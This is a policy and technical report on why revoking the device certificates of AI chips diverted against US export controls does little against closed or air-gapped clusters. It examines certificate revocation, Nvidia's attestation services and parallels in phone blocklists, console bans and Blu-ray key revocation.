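# Revoking the identities of diverted AI chips, and why it fails in closed private clusters

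## How a chip's identity is revoked and who has to act on it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers US restrictions on who may receive the most capable of these chips. Excluded buyers still get chips through smuggling, resale and front companies. A diverted chip is one that has reached a user, place or use its export terms forbid. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that computing power is hard to track or reclaim after diversion.

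Many recent accelerators have a device identity, which consists of a secret key held in the chip and a certificate in which the maker vouches for that key. Website certificates work in much the same way, and the companies that issue them can revoke them. A chip's maker, or a government acting through the maker, could likewise revoke the identity of a chip found to have been diverted.

To revoke a chip's certificate, the issuer publishes a statement that nobody should trust the certificate any longer. This changes a record that other people consult, but it doesn't change the chip. The operator of a closed cluster holds all the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and software it needs, and serves only its own users. It may never deal with anyone who consults the record, in which case revoking its chips would achieve nothing. Whether this argument holds depends on how certificates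 work and who has to act after a revocation.

### The key and the chain of certificates

A device identity starts with two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The maker puts the private key in the chip during manufacture, and the design is meant to keep it there. Nvidia, for instance, fuses a private key into each GPU, according to the security analysis *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The chip can sign a message with its private key, and anyone who has the public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key. To rule out a recorded reply, the checker sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign. When the signed message also includes which firmware and settings the chip is running, the procedure is called attestation.

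The checker needs a certificate to tell who made the chip, because a public key alone does not show this. A certificate is a short file, signed by its issuer, that ties a public key to a named holder. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard format for the internet. Each certificate includes a serial number, the issuer's name, a start date and an expiry date.

Makers usually keep their most important key, the root key, away from the factory floor. They use it to certify a few intermediate authorities, which in turn certify the chips. To verify a chip, a checker tests the signature on the chip's certificate with the key in the certificate above it, then tests that certificate the same way, and so on until it reaches a root certificate it already holds and trusts. If every signature is correct and no certificate has expired, the chip is a genuine product of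 that maker.

A chip's certificate can be checked without contacting the maker. Cooper and colleagues explain that certificates can cross untrusted networks and sit in unsecured storage because anyone can test the signature and the dates independently. A laptop with the root certificate and a clock can do it. This independence is also why revocation needs a separate mechanism, since a correct signature stays correct whatever the maker later learns about the chip.

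### Revocation lists and status queries

The older way to announce revocations is for the issuer to regularly publish a signed, dated list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The standard gives hourly, daily and weekly as example intervals. A checker that follows the standard verifies the certificate's signature, then obtains a "suitably recent" list and looks for the certificate's serial number on it. Local policy determines what counts as recent. A new revocation doesn't appear until the next list is published, so with weekly lists a certificate can keep passing for up to a week after the issuer decides to revoke it.

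The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) shortens the wait by letting the checker query the issuer's server about one certificate, instead of fetching a list, and get back a signed answer. *RFC 6960* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines three answers: good, revoked and unknown. "Good" means, at a minimum, that the issuer has revoked no current certificate with that serial number. It need not mean that such a certificate ever existed. "Revoked" may mean a permanent revocation or a temporary hold, which would suit a chip whose whereabouts are still under investigation.

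Each OCSP answer also includes the time the issuer last knew the status to be correct and, usually, a time by which newer information will be available. Checkers must reject the answer after that second time. Issuers may prepare answers in advance, so even an online answer can give the status as it was some hours earlier.

Under the standard, a checker that gets no reply about a certificate's status suspends acceptance of the certificate until it gets one. This makes the check fail-closed, meaning that the transaction stops if the check cannot finish. Fail-open software lets the transaction continue anyway. The choice matters because OCSP error messages are unsigned and anyone who controls the checker's network connection can drop the query. If the checking software runs on the operator's own premises, the operator can prevent a "revoked" reply from arriving, and a fail-open checker will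 then accept the revoked certificate.

Revoking a chip's certificate because the chip was diverted also goes beyond what the system was designed to do. Cooper and colleagues list a change of name, a holder leaving the organisation, and a known or suspected leak of the private key as examples of reasons to revoke. A diverted chip's key has not leaked, and the statement in its certificate that the key belongs to this genuine chip is still true. The issuer is revoking a statement about authenticity because it objects to the company that now has the chip. The formats allow this, but someone checking only whether a chip is genuine might reasonably see no reason to act on the revocation.

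### One chip, before and after

In a hypothetical case, a chip maker sells chip 4471 in January to a data-centre company in a permitted country. In June the maker randomly selects the chip and asks the company to send it back at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests like this to test whether chips are still where they should be. The company cannot produce the chip, and investigators find that a broker resold it to a firm that the export terms exclude. On 1 July the maker looks up the certificate it issued for 4471 and revokes it.

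Even this much requires decent records. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a hall only if they have a list of which chips should be there. The licence applications and export filings that BIS holds cover cumulative shipments, not current inventories. The maker must also match the number on the casing to the right certificate. If it knew only that some chips from one factory had been diverted, it could revoke the factory's intermediate certificate, but that would invalidate the identity of every chip certified there, including those of honest owners.

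On 2 July, the issuer adds the serial number of 4471's certificate and the date of revocation to its record. Its server will then return "revoked" to anyone who checks the certificate's status, and the next revocation list will include the serial number.

The chip has not changed. It has the same private key in its fuses, the same correctly signed certificate in its memory and the same firmware, and it multiplies matrices as fast as it did on 30 June. If someone requests an attestation, it will produce a valid one. The maker has not sent it a message, and a chip of this design would not act on one if it did.

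A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes devices that derive some identity keys partly from their firmware or their owner's settings. Changing those inputs produces a new key and deactivates any certificate issued for the old one, but restoring them brings the old key back. The specification distinguishes this from revocation, which requires the issuer to use a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list.

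### Four conditions

For the entry about 4471 to cost its new operator anything, four things have to happen:

1. The chip presents its identity to somebody.
2. That party checks the certificate's current status, and not just the signatures.
3. That party controls something the operator needs.
4. On finding the certificate revoked, that party refuses to provide it.

*RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms for the roles involved. The attester is the device that reports on itself, the verifier appraises the report, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to grant or withhold. In one of the paper's examples, the relying party is a server that holds a machine-learning model and releases it, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass. All four conditions can be met there. If the server's owner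 has configured it to require an unrevoked certificate, it will not release the model to 4471.

Revocation has no effect if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, the chip may never have to present its certificate, because training a model does not in itself require a device signature. The operator loads data from its own disks, runs the chips and saves the result, and if nobody asks for an attestation, nobody sees the certificate. Even when somebody does ask, an operator with a mixed fleet might have a clean chip answer while chip 4471 does the work. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this kind of substitution and require that the report be securely tied to the machine it describes, but a check that doesn't enforce this requirement will miss the substitution.

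Suppose 4471 does present its identity, to a company that tests only the chain of signatures. It passes, and it would also pass if the company consulted a revocation list from June. A subtler version of this failure occurs in what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, in which the attester obtains a result from the verifier once and shows it to one relying party after another. If 4471 got its result on 30 June, it can keep presenting that result until the relying parties decide it is too old.

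A cluster can attest its machines rigorously and still be unaffected by the maker's revocations. One organisation may be both verifier and relying party, and owners may prefer to certify their own devices. In the Open Compute Project's draft, the data-centre operator checks each arriving device against the maker's root, then issues its own certificate for the device, which chains to the operator's root. From then on, the operator's internal checks rely on that root alone. Operators have legitimate reasons to do this, since it gives a fleet from several vendors one consistent system and protects it if a vendor's keys are stolen. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network card now on sale, the ConnectX-9, that has spare slots for customers' own certificate chains. But an operator that uses its own certificates has no need to consult the maker's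 revocations again, and one that knowingly bought diverted chips has good reason not to.

Closed clusters differ from other clusters most in whether the party checking a chip's identity controls something the operator needs. A model server has power over an operator that wants its model, but refusing service in July does not take back weights the operator downloaded in May. A researcher who queries chip 4471 out of curiosity and learns of the revocation also has nothing to withhold, but could tell BIS.

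Someone still has to decide to refuse a chip whose identity has been revoked. In the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, the owner of the relying party sets the policy for acting on attestation results, and that policy may be to log the finding and continue. A hosting company might do that because the customer pays well, because it fears the revocation is a mistake, or because its own government dislikes American export rules. The issuer cannot overrule the company through the certificate system. It can only complain or find legal or commercial leverage over the company.

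The relying party can be part of the same device that is being attested. Birkholz and colleagues also give the example of a watchdog timer, kept in a protected part of a device, that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. Proposals for expiring licences, such as the one in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), similarly build the refusal into the chip. The argument about closed clusters does not cover these proposals, because it concerns revocation on chips that do not enforce any restrictions on themselves.

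### How much work a refusal can deny

The conditions can be turned into a rough sum. List the operator's contacts with the outside world. For each one, let w be the share of the cluster's useful work that depends on the contact, p the chance that the contact checks the chips' identity and current status, and h the chance that, having found a revocation, it refuses. The expected share of work denied is then

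L = w₁p₁h₁ + w₂p₂h₂ + …

with one term for each contact. The terms are products because the conditions are joint, and a zero anywhere in a term wipes it out. Presentation and a fresh check both go into p, control goes into w, and refusal is h.

The numbers in this example are invented. If p and h are both 0.9, which is generous to the enforcer, an operator that works wholly through one checking host (w = 1) loses 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. An operator with the same chips and the same host, but with only a fiftieth of its work depending on that host (w = 0.02), loses 1.6%. Perfect checking, with p and h both at 1, would raise that loss only to 2%, because the loss can't exceed w.

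A less tidy operator might do 60% of its work entirely in-house and the rest through three contacts:

| Outside contact | w | p | h | Work denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace where it sells spare capacity | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20.25% |
| Supplier of software updates | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.25% |
| Public site with free models to download | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0% |
| All three | 0.40 | | | 22.5% |

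The figures are averages over possible outcomes. An operator with a single host has an 81% chance of losing everything and a 19% chance of losing nothing, not a guaranteed 81% slowdown. w has to be measured after the operator has looked for substitutes. If another marketplace would take the same business without checking, the operator's dependence on this one is close to zero, however much work passes through it today.

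The sum is wrong when a cluster can't run without a contact it rarely uses. It assumes that losing a contact with w = 0.02 stops only 2% of the work. But if that contact supplies a monthly software key that the whole cluster needs, its true w is 1, and with p and h at 0.9 the expected loss is again 81%. Stockpiles make w harder to estimate, because an operator with two years of spare parts still depends on its parts supplier but wouldn't be affected by losing it until the parts ran out. Traffic volume is a poor guide to w, so estimating it for a real cluster means asking what would stop without the contact, and when.

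### Air-gapped, self-sufficient and dependent clusters

Clusters fall roughly into three kinds by how much they need from outsiders. An air-gapped cluster has no outside network connection, and files enter only on physical media. A networked but self-sufficient cluster is connected to the internet, perhaps so that staff can log in from home, but has its own weights, data and software and would keep running if every outside company refused to deal with it. A dependent cluster needs outside companies to keep running. It may sit in another company's building under a contract that requires attestation, sell computing time to customers who check what they are renting, or fetch models from a server that releases them only to approved chips.

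Revocation works against clusters that depend on outsiders, provided those outsiders check certificates and refuse revoked chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related tool, cloud companies' power to cut off customers who break the rules. He rates it as deployable today, but customers can move to providers in laxer jurisdictions, and computers on the user's own premises are "entirely outside this mechanism's reach". Unlike a cloud company, which owns the machines it withholds, a certificate issuer does not own the diverted chip, so it needs another party to refuse the operator something the operator wants.

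Revocation has no effect on an air-gapped cluster, because no outside party can query the chips over a network and the people inside do not want to enforce the maker's revocation against themselves. Strictly, the operator's dealings with outsiders must be cut off too, because a supplier could demand a signed attestation, carried out on a disc, before handing over an update. But an air gap is not necessary, and a networked cluster that is self-sufficient is just as safe from revocation. Outsiders could query its chips' identities and the issuer's server is within reach, but nobody who has something to withhold from the operator makes the check.

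An air-gapped cluster can still receive revocation lists. The issuer's signature protects a list from tampering however it travels, so a site that wanted to honour a maker's revocations could bring in the latest list on a disc each week. A military laboratory worried about counterfeit parts might well do so.

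## Nvidia's attestation service, with and without a network connection

Nvidia already runs the services through which it could revoke a chip. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company opened an OCSP service in July 2023 to report the status of certificates for the H100, its flagship data-centre GPU at the time, and extended it in August 2024 to the switches that link GPUs together. A second service holds reference measurements, which are signed fingerprints of the firmware Nvidia expects its chips to run. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, checks a chip's signed report using the other two and returns a verdict.

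Nvidia offers these services mainly for confidential computing, a mode in which a server's main processor and its GPUs protect a customer's data and code from the machine's owner. For example, a hospital could process patient records on rented hardware without letting the hosting company read them. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, treats the host as a possible attacker. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the main processor shields from everything else on it. That virtual machine must verify that a GPU is genuine before sending it anything. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the later H200, was the first with this mode. Red Hat (2026) lists the Blackwell and Rubin generations as supporting it too.

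### From the random challenge to the verdict

Attestation starts when software on the server generates a random number and passes it to the GPU. Nertney gives a minimum length of 128 bits, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* now specifies 256. A remote party that wants proof that the report is new should choose the number itself, which Nvidia's software allows.

The GPU puts the number into a report together with measurements of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives again at every full reset. The permanent identity key in the chip's fuses certifies the attestation key. On the H100, the chain up to Nvidia's root has five certificates, and Nvidia's software rejects a chain of any other length.

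In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported loading a modified driver on the server and still passing attestation. A reply explained that the GPU measures its fuses, its built-in firmware and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A pass also does not show who has the chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists all the fields of the verdict, which include the hardware model, a unique device number and the firmware versions, but no owner or location.

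After checking the signatures, the verifier queries the OCSP service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample response from September 2024 that is valid for 24 hours. The device certificates in Intel's (2026) sample verdict for two Blackwell chips expire on 31 December 9999, so Nvidia can't wait for a diverted chip's certificate to lapse. If the chip is genuine and its firmware is unmodified, only the OCSP response would count against it.

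The verifier also fetches the reference measurements for the chip's firmware and driver versions and compares them with the report. These measurements have their own certificates, which Nvidia can revoke to withdraw a faulty driver or firmware version. If everything matches, the hosted service issues a token that has an expiry time and is signed with a certificate that lasts 24 hours. The expiry time limits how long a revoked chip can keep presenting a token issued before its revocation.

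In the last step, as Nertney describes it, the relying party decides whether to let the device communicate or block it, and Nvidia has no part in that decision.

### Who runs each step

The guide Nvidia published with *Release/v2.3.0* of its attestation software describes three ways to divide the work. In the hosted arrangement, the customer's machine collects the report and Nvidia's cloud checks it. In the local arrangement, which Nvidia calls hybrid, the customer's machine checks the report but still gets the data it needs to do so from Nvidia. The customer-managed arrangement uses a product called Trust Outpost, which keeps that data on the customer's premises.

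| Step | Nvidia-hosted | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signed report | Customer's machine | Customer's machine | Customer's machine |
| Check signatures, compare measurements, issue the verdict | Nvidia's cloud | Customer's machine | Customer's premises |
| Supply revocation status | Nvidia's OCSP service | Nvidia's OCSP service | Copy on the customer's premises |
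| Supply reference measurements | Nvidia's reference service | Nvidia's reference service | Copy on the customer's premises |
| Act on the verdict | Relying party | Relying party | Relying party |

Nvidia rates the hosted arrangement as the most secure of the three and the least work to operate. It also reveals the most about its users. Nvidia states in its *Introduction* to the hosted service that it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, so a firm that submitted a smuggled chip's report would give Nvidia both the chip's identity and a network address. Nvidia lists its purposes as running the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting, and does not mention export enforcement. Location checks belong to a separate product, Fleet Intelligence. A local verifier discloses less, although every OCSP query must still identify the certificate being checked.

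Customer accounts give Nvidia some further control. Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 all three services would require an API key, which customers get by opening an account. In its June 2026 instructions, Intel still describes the key for the hosted service as optional, warning only that requests without one may be slowed or interrupted. If Nvidia does require keys, it could close the account of a customer it suspects of holding diverted chips. The customer would then lose access to attestation, which is a serious loss only if it needs attestation.

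### What a "revoked" answer does

When the OCSP service reports that Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, the attestation fails. The hosted service returns an error code for revocation, 5002, with an empty set of results. In its troubleshooting guide, Nvidia recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. The newer verdict format has fields for the certificate's status, which can read "revoked", and for the reason. If Nvidia has only placed the certificate on temporary hold, the verdict includes a warning, but Nvidia does not say in its description of the format whether the chip passes overall.

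Nvidia does not describe any signal sent to the GPU after a revocation, or any slowdown or shutdown. The recommendation to replace the device is advice to a person, who can ignore it.

In confidential-computing mode, however, a failed attestation can leave a GPU unable to do any work. A GPU in this mode accepts no workloads until it is in what Nvidia calls the ready state. According to the documentation for Nvidia's current attestation software, passing attestation does not put the GPU in that state automatically, so the user or the software that manages the cluster has to do it explicitly. Google Cloud tells its customers to do this with a one-line command after each reboot. NVIDIA (2025) warns in an operations guide that if the state goes back to zero after attestation, the driver fails to load and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine.

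A cloud company could use this to keep revoked GPUs idle, by having its management software issue the command only after the GPU passes attestation. But the company itself would have to enforce the revocation. The command in Google's instructions contains no attestation result, and Nvidia does not say that the GPU checks whether attestation succeeded before accepting the command.

An operator can avoid the ready-state requirement by turning confidential computing off, which the host can do with a command and a reset. Nertney describes the off setting as standard operation for the H100. Nvidia describes no step in ordinary computing that would need its attestation services, though it does not say outright that ordinary computing never uses them. Its software can also attest GPUs outside confidential-computing mode, but as a separate program that the owner may choose to run.

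A hardware repair provides some evidence that a GPU can fail attestation and keep computing. Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently disable faulty memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs, which changes what those chips report about themselves. Nvidia explains in an advisory that some older drivers do not recognise the change, so attestation fails even though the repair lets the GPUs keep operating normally. This failure comes from a mismatched measurement, not a revoked certificate, but Nvidia would be unlikely to describe the chips this way if failing attestation disabled them.

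When an H100 starts up, it checks its firmware for Nvidia's signature and will not run firmware that lacks it. This check requires no network connection and no cooperation from the owner. Nvidia could presumably have tied device revocation to the same mechanism, but nothing in its documentation suggests that it has. If chip 4471, the diverted chip in the earlier example, were an H100 in standard operation, its new operator could train models on it without learning of the revocation.

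### An air-gapped H200 system

Owners who want an attestation result have trouble getting one without a network connection. In 2025 a user on Nvidia's developer forum described setting up an H200 system with a confidential virtual machine in an air-gapped environment. Attestation failed because the request to the OCSP service timed out. The user had chosen the local verifier, but found that it still needed network access to Nvidia's OCSP and reference services.

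Intel describes the same dependence in its own attestation product, which can use a local Nvidia verifier. The verifier compares measurements locally instead of calling Nvidia's hosted checking service, but the reference measurements and certificate status still come from Nvidia.

The forum user's attestation was fail-closed, and it would have failed whether or not Nvidia had revoked the chip. Any H200 in that room would have failed, including one bought legally. The failure mattered only because the user wanted a passing result. An air-gapped operator that runs its GPUs in standard mode and never requests attestation would not encounter the problem.

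Nvidia offers Trust Outpost for sites like this. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* explains that it stores reference and OCSP data on the customer's premises and suits air-gapped systems and organisations with strict rules about where data may go. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. Nvidia could refuse one to a buyer it distrusts, but a closed cluster that doesn't need attestation can run without Trust Outpost.

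### Stale copies

Nertney noted in 2023 that local verification at truly air-gapped sites might rely on stale revocation data. A verifier has no reason to doubt an old "good" answer except its age.

According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, Nvidia's development kit keeps a stored OCSP response for a period the user chooses, but never past the time the next update is due. If responses last 24 hours, as in Nvidia's sample, an air-gapped site following this rule would need fresh data delivered every day.

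Suppose a site instead brings in new data on a disc every Monday, and Nvidia revokes one of the site's chips on a Tuesday. A verifier that enforces the 24-hour limit passes all the chips on Monday and rejects all of them from Tuesday until the next disc. A verifier that accepts answers up to a week old keeps the site running, but passes the revoked chip for another six days. If the discs stop coming, a verifier with no age limit passes the revoked chip indefinitely. Nvidia does not say in its public description of Trust Outpost how often it refreshes its copy or how old an answer it will accept.

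Old reference measurements mostly cause the opposite error. If a site installs firmware newer than its copy of the measurements, the verifier can't find a matching record and fails a good chip. Here too, the customer decides when to update the copy. According to a wiki page from the IETF, which sets internet standards, replies from Nvidia's reference service contain no caching instructions, so each client has to apply its own rule.

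A user raised the problem in Nvidia's public code repository, nvtrust, as part of issue 135, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*. The user wanted to protect model weights on shared H100 and B200 machines and had found no documented refresh interval or caching strategy for local verification. They asked Nvidia to recommend intervals and to explain who should control the stored list, so that nobody can get a revoked chip accepted by supplying an old one. This is one request from someone who says they are fairly new to GPUs, but the question about control is a good one.

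The party that relies on the verdict should control the copy, or at least set its maximum age and check it. An operator whose chips are being checked has a motive to keep the copy as it was before the revocation. It can't forge a "good" answer, because it lacks Nvidia's signing key, but it can replay an old one. The usual defence, as with the chip's own report, is for the verifier to put a fresh random number in its OCSP query and require it back in the reply. In February 2025 Nvidia made this number optional in its software and let users set the address of the OCSP server. Both changes make it easier to run a local store for honest reasons, but they would also help an operator feed its verifier old answers.

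An operator that also controls the verifier hardly needs such tricks. It could remove the revocation check, because Nvidia publishes the verifier's source code under a licence that permits modification.

### Owners who check themselves and owners who must convince a customer

An owner that attests its own chips is its own relying party. It may want to detect counterfeits or hardware that someone altered in transit. A firm that bought diverted chips might worry about this more than most, since it would have trouble getting help from Nvidia if the chips were bad. But it can check for both problems using the signatures and measurements alone. The OCSP response adds only that Nvidia objects to where the chip ended up. The owner already knew that when it bought the chip, and would waste the money it spent if it refused to use it.

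Nvidia built its attestation system for confidential computing, which protects a tenant from a host. The tenant checks the GPU because it does not trust the host. In a closed cluster the host and the tenant are the same organisation, so no tenant has that reason to check.

A company that sells confidential computing to outsiders is in a different position because its customers can check the GPUs themselves. Red Hat describes protected GPUs as opening up shared infrastructure, such as cloud and colocation sites, to customers whose data-protection needs had ruled it out, and includes attesting the GPU before use among the steps. The customer's virtual machine can run the check, choose the random number and query Nvidia directly or through a verifier the customer trusts. The customer, not the host, decides how old an answer to accept. The host could block the connection to Nvidia, but a customer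 that insists on a current answer would then get no verdict and send no data.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft specification for Microsoft's Azure cloud, covers cases in which a relying party, such as this customer, must verify the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs together before it releases secrets or encryption keys. It requires cryptographic proof that the parts belong together, which makes it harder for a host to use a clean GPU's attestation in place of a revoked one's. Outside owners of model weights can require the same proof before releasing the keys to their models.

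Intel's service, which can do this kind of combined check, issues no token if it relies on Nvidia's hosted verifier and that verifier is unavailable. The service can check up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a single overall result for the group. Intel recommends this result as the main field for customers to test. A host that put one revoked GPU in an eight-GPU server could therefore lose a confidential-computing customer for the whole server.

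Such a host would lose business after a revocation and could do little about it except replace the chip. It could still use the revoked GPU for its own work or rent it to customers who never ask for attestation.

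## Blocked phones, banned consoles and revoked disc players

Several industries already block individual devices by identity after they are sold. Mobile networks refuse stolen phones, console makers ban consoles from online play, and the film industry can revoke disc players and televisions. These blocks mostly leave the device itself unchanged, as revocation does with chip 4471, so they depend on the same four conditions: presentation, a current check, control and refusal.

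### Stolen phones and the shared list

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number, the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity). Farrell (2015) explains in *Preventing phone theft and robbery* that a phone sends this number when it logs in to a network, along with the identity of its SIM card, which determines who gets the bill. Replacing the SIM card changes who gets the bill but not the IMEI, so a stolen phone still sends the same IMEI to every network it joins.

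The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, keeps a shared Block List of phones reported lost or stolen. Under its *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), operators, insurers, manufacturers and other approved companies can add phones to the list, but only operators that can continually check and block phones may download it. Each of these operators regularly receives a file of changes, filtered by its preferences, and loads it into the database its network checks.

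The GSMA cannot make an operator act on the list. It describes the download as information that helps operators decide which devices to block on their own networks. GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) criticizes some participating operators that "cherry-pick" by allowing phones stolen in particular countries onto their networks.

If an operator blocks a phone, the user loses calls, texts and mobile data. The phone still runs, can go online over Wi-Fi and has some value for parts.

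The bigger gap is geographical. The GSMA counted about 130 participating operators out of roughly 800 worldwide at the end of 2024. A police witness quoted in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), from a British parliamentary inquiry into phone theft, put coverage at about 10% of operators, with little in most of Africa, the Far East and the Middle East. Both figures overstate the protection, because exporters can choose destinations with little coverage. In the earlier sum, p may be close to 1 in London, but the exporter cares about p in the country where the phone ends up, and that can be zero.

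London's police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where each had reconnected to the internet. They concluded that about 75% of stolen phones leave the country, with Algeria and China (including Hong Kong) each taking about 28%. A second witness told the committee that around 75% of the exported phones in the sample were in use again overseas. It is hard to see how both figures can come from the same reconnection data, since a phone that never reconnects can't be located this way. The BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* later reported the police estimate that 78% of stolen devices connect to overseas networks. By any of these figures, a large share of the phones that British networks would block are working abroad.

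Stolen phones also keep much of their value. The police said that a stolen phone that costs £1,000 to £1,300 new sells for £300 to £400 on London's streets.

### Effects on theft

Few good studies have examined whether blocking phones reduces theft. In 2006 British operators agreed to block at least 80% of phones reported stolen and to share the details across networks within 48 hours. The industry evaluated the scheme itself and declared it a success. Nine years later, Farrell reviewed the evidence and asked for an independent evaluation with a transparent method.

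Colombia went further than Britain. Since 2011 its operators have had to block phones on a national list of lost and stolen devices and admit only phones on a second list of those legally imported or bought. Castañeda (2020), in *Ensayo y error*, analysed the results for Fundación Karisma, a digital-rights group that had already criticised the register on privacy grounds. An average of around 100,000 phones a month were listed as stolen, with no upward or downward trend. In 2016 operators blocked about 281,000 phones a month for being unregistered, compared with 111,000 for being stolen.

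Colombia's telecoms regulator was more positive. TVyVideo reports that the regulator's impact study for 2015 to 2017 credited the anti-theft rules with reducing blocks due to theft. Yet the counts that the regulator gave Castañeda rose over those years, from about 1.10 million to 1.31 million. The decrease may be relative to one of the hypothetical scenarios that the study used for comparison. Castañeda's figures can't show how much theft there would have been without the register, but they make a large effect unlikely.

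Makers can also refuse service, and they have more reach than any one network. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 to stop anyone reactivating an erased iPhone without the owner's permission. SC Magazine reported that iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco between January 2013 and December 2014. But according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, thefts fell by only 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and rose by 32% in Seattle. These are before-and-after counts without a control group, and the spread between cities suggests that much besides the lock affected thefts.

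From October 2023, London's police pressed Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone reported stolen. Phones rely on those services in both Algiers and London, so this would close the geographical gap. In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* announced that Apple had changed its security system worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse or resell. The force said that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated, but gave no figure.

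Phone thefts in London fell by 18% in the year to May 2026. Apple's change may have contributed, but the police were also making hundreds of arrests, and the decline had started earlier. Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* gives 81,439 thefts and robberies for 2024 and 71,867 for 2025. These totals can't show how much, if at all, Apple's change contributed.

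### Banned consoles

A console ban applies in every country because the maker runs the only online service the console can use. Nintendo's *Error Code*, a support page for the Switch and Switch 2, explains that a console showing this error is permanently banned from connecting online because of a breach of the user agreements. Nintendo controls the service, checks the console's identity and refuses the connection, so all four conditions hold whenever a banned console tries to connect.

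How much the owner loses depends on how much of the console's use goes through Nintendo. Notebookcheck reports that the owner of a banned Switch 2 cannot buy from Nintendo's online shop or install games from Game-Key Cards, which are physical cards that hold only a key, so the console has to download the game. Nintendo's support page describes the ban only as a loss of online access, so a game that is complete on its card should still run offline, as should an installed game that needs no online check.

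Nintendo's updated user agreement goes further, allowing the company to make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if its owner tampers with the protections on Nintendo's account services (Fortune, 2025). TechRadar suggests that "in part" might mean losing online services in games, and notes that the British version of the agreement is less drastic. These terms do not show that the console contains a mechanism for disabling it completely, or that Nintendo has used one.

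In September 2026 many Switch 2 owners said they had been banned without cause. Within days several said that Nintendo had lifted their bans and that customer support had blamed a server error. Nintendo could reverse the bans remotely because it controlled access to the service. The police made a similar argument to the parliamentary committee, saying that a cloud company that blocks the wrong phone can unblock it.

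Nintendo can gain more control over consoles without changing the ban. Each game that it or another publisher sells as a download or on a Game-Key Card raises w, the share of the console's use that depends on Nintendo. An owner with many complete game cards has a low w and is in much the same position as a cluster operator who has already downloaded the weights.

### Discs that a revoked player cannot decrypt

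Phones and consoles can be refused service only when they connect to a network. Disc players might never go online, so the film industry put the revocation data on the discs.

Blu-ray discs use a scheme called AACS (Advanced Access Content System). Each licensed player holds a set of secret device keys. The film on the disc is encrypted, and a player needs a number called the media key to decrypt it. The disc carries several encrypted copies of this number in a media key block. A player can decrypt one of these copies with its device keys unless it has been revoked.

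A simplified example with eight players shows how this is possible. A tree groups the players into pairs, then fours, then all eight, and every player and every group has its own key. Each player receives its own key and the keys of the groups it belongs to. Player 3, for instance, holds four keys, labelled 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. As long as the licensing body has revoked no players, a disc needs only one copy of the media key, encrypted under key 1–8.

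To revoke player 3, the licensing body has to stop using all four keys that player holds. New discs carry three copies of the media key, one encrypted under each of the keys for players 1–2, player 4 and players 5–8. Every player except player 3 holds one of those keys.

AACS uses a more compact version of this idea, which Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech published in 2001. If r players are revoked, the block needs at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies, however many players are in use. Their paper was about "stateless" receivers, which cannot update what they store after they leave the factory. These devices need no network connection, clock or memory of earlier revocations, because each disc contains everything needed to exclude revoked devices.

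This part of AACS doesn't rely on the revoked player following the rules either, because a player that broke every rule in its licence would still lack the key. The publisher withholds something the owner wants, just as a model server withholds weights from a revoked chip. But the publisher can do this only with new discs. A disc pressed before the revocation contains a copy of the media key that player 3 can decrypt, and a standalone player will go on playing it.

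Computer disc drives add a second mechanism, and this one depends on the drive following the rules. The drive and the player software check each other's certificates before the drive will work with the software. Discs carry signed lists of revoked software and revoked drives, and a compliant drive stores the newest list it has read. After reading a recent disc, the drive blocks revoked software even with an older disc. The licensing body used these powers in 2007 to expire the keys of some software players after a leak. Corel, which made one of them, WinDVD, issued a free update and warned customers that protected discs would stop playing without it.

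### Televisions that a player refuses

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts the link between a player and a screen. Before sending protected video, the player reads the screen's identity, confirms that the screen holds genuine keys, and checks the identity against a revocation list. If the screen is on the list, the player does not send the video.

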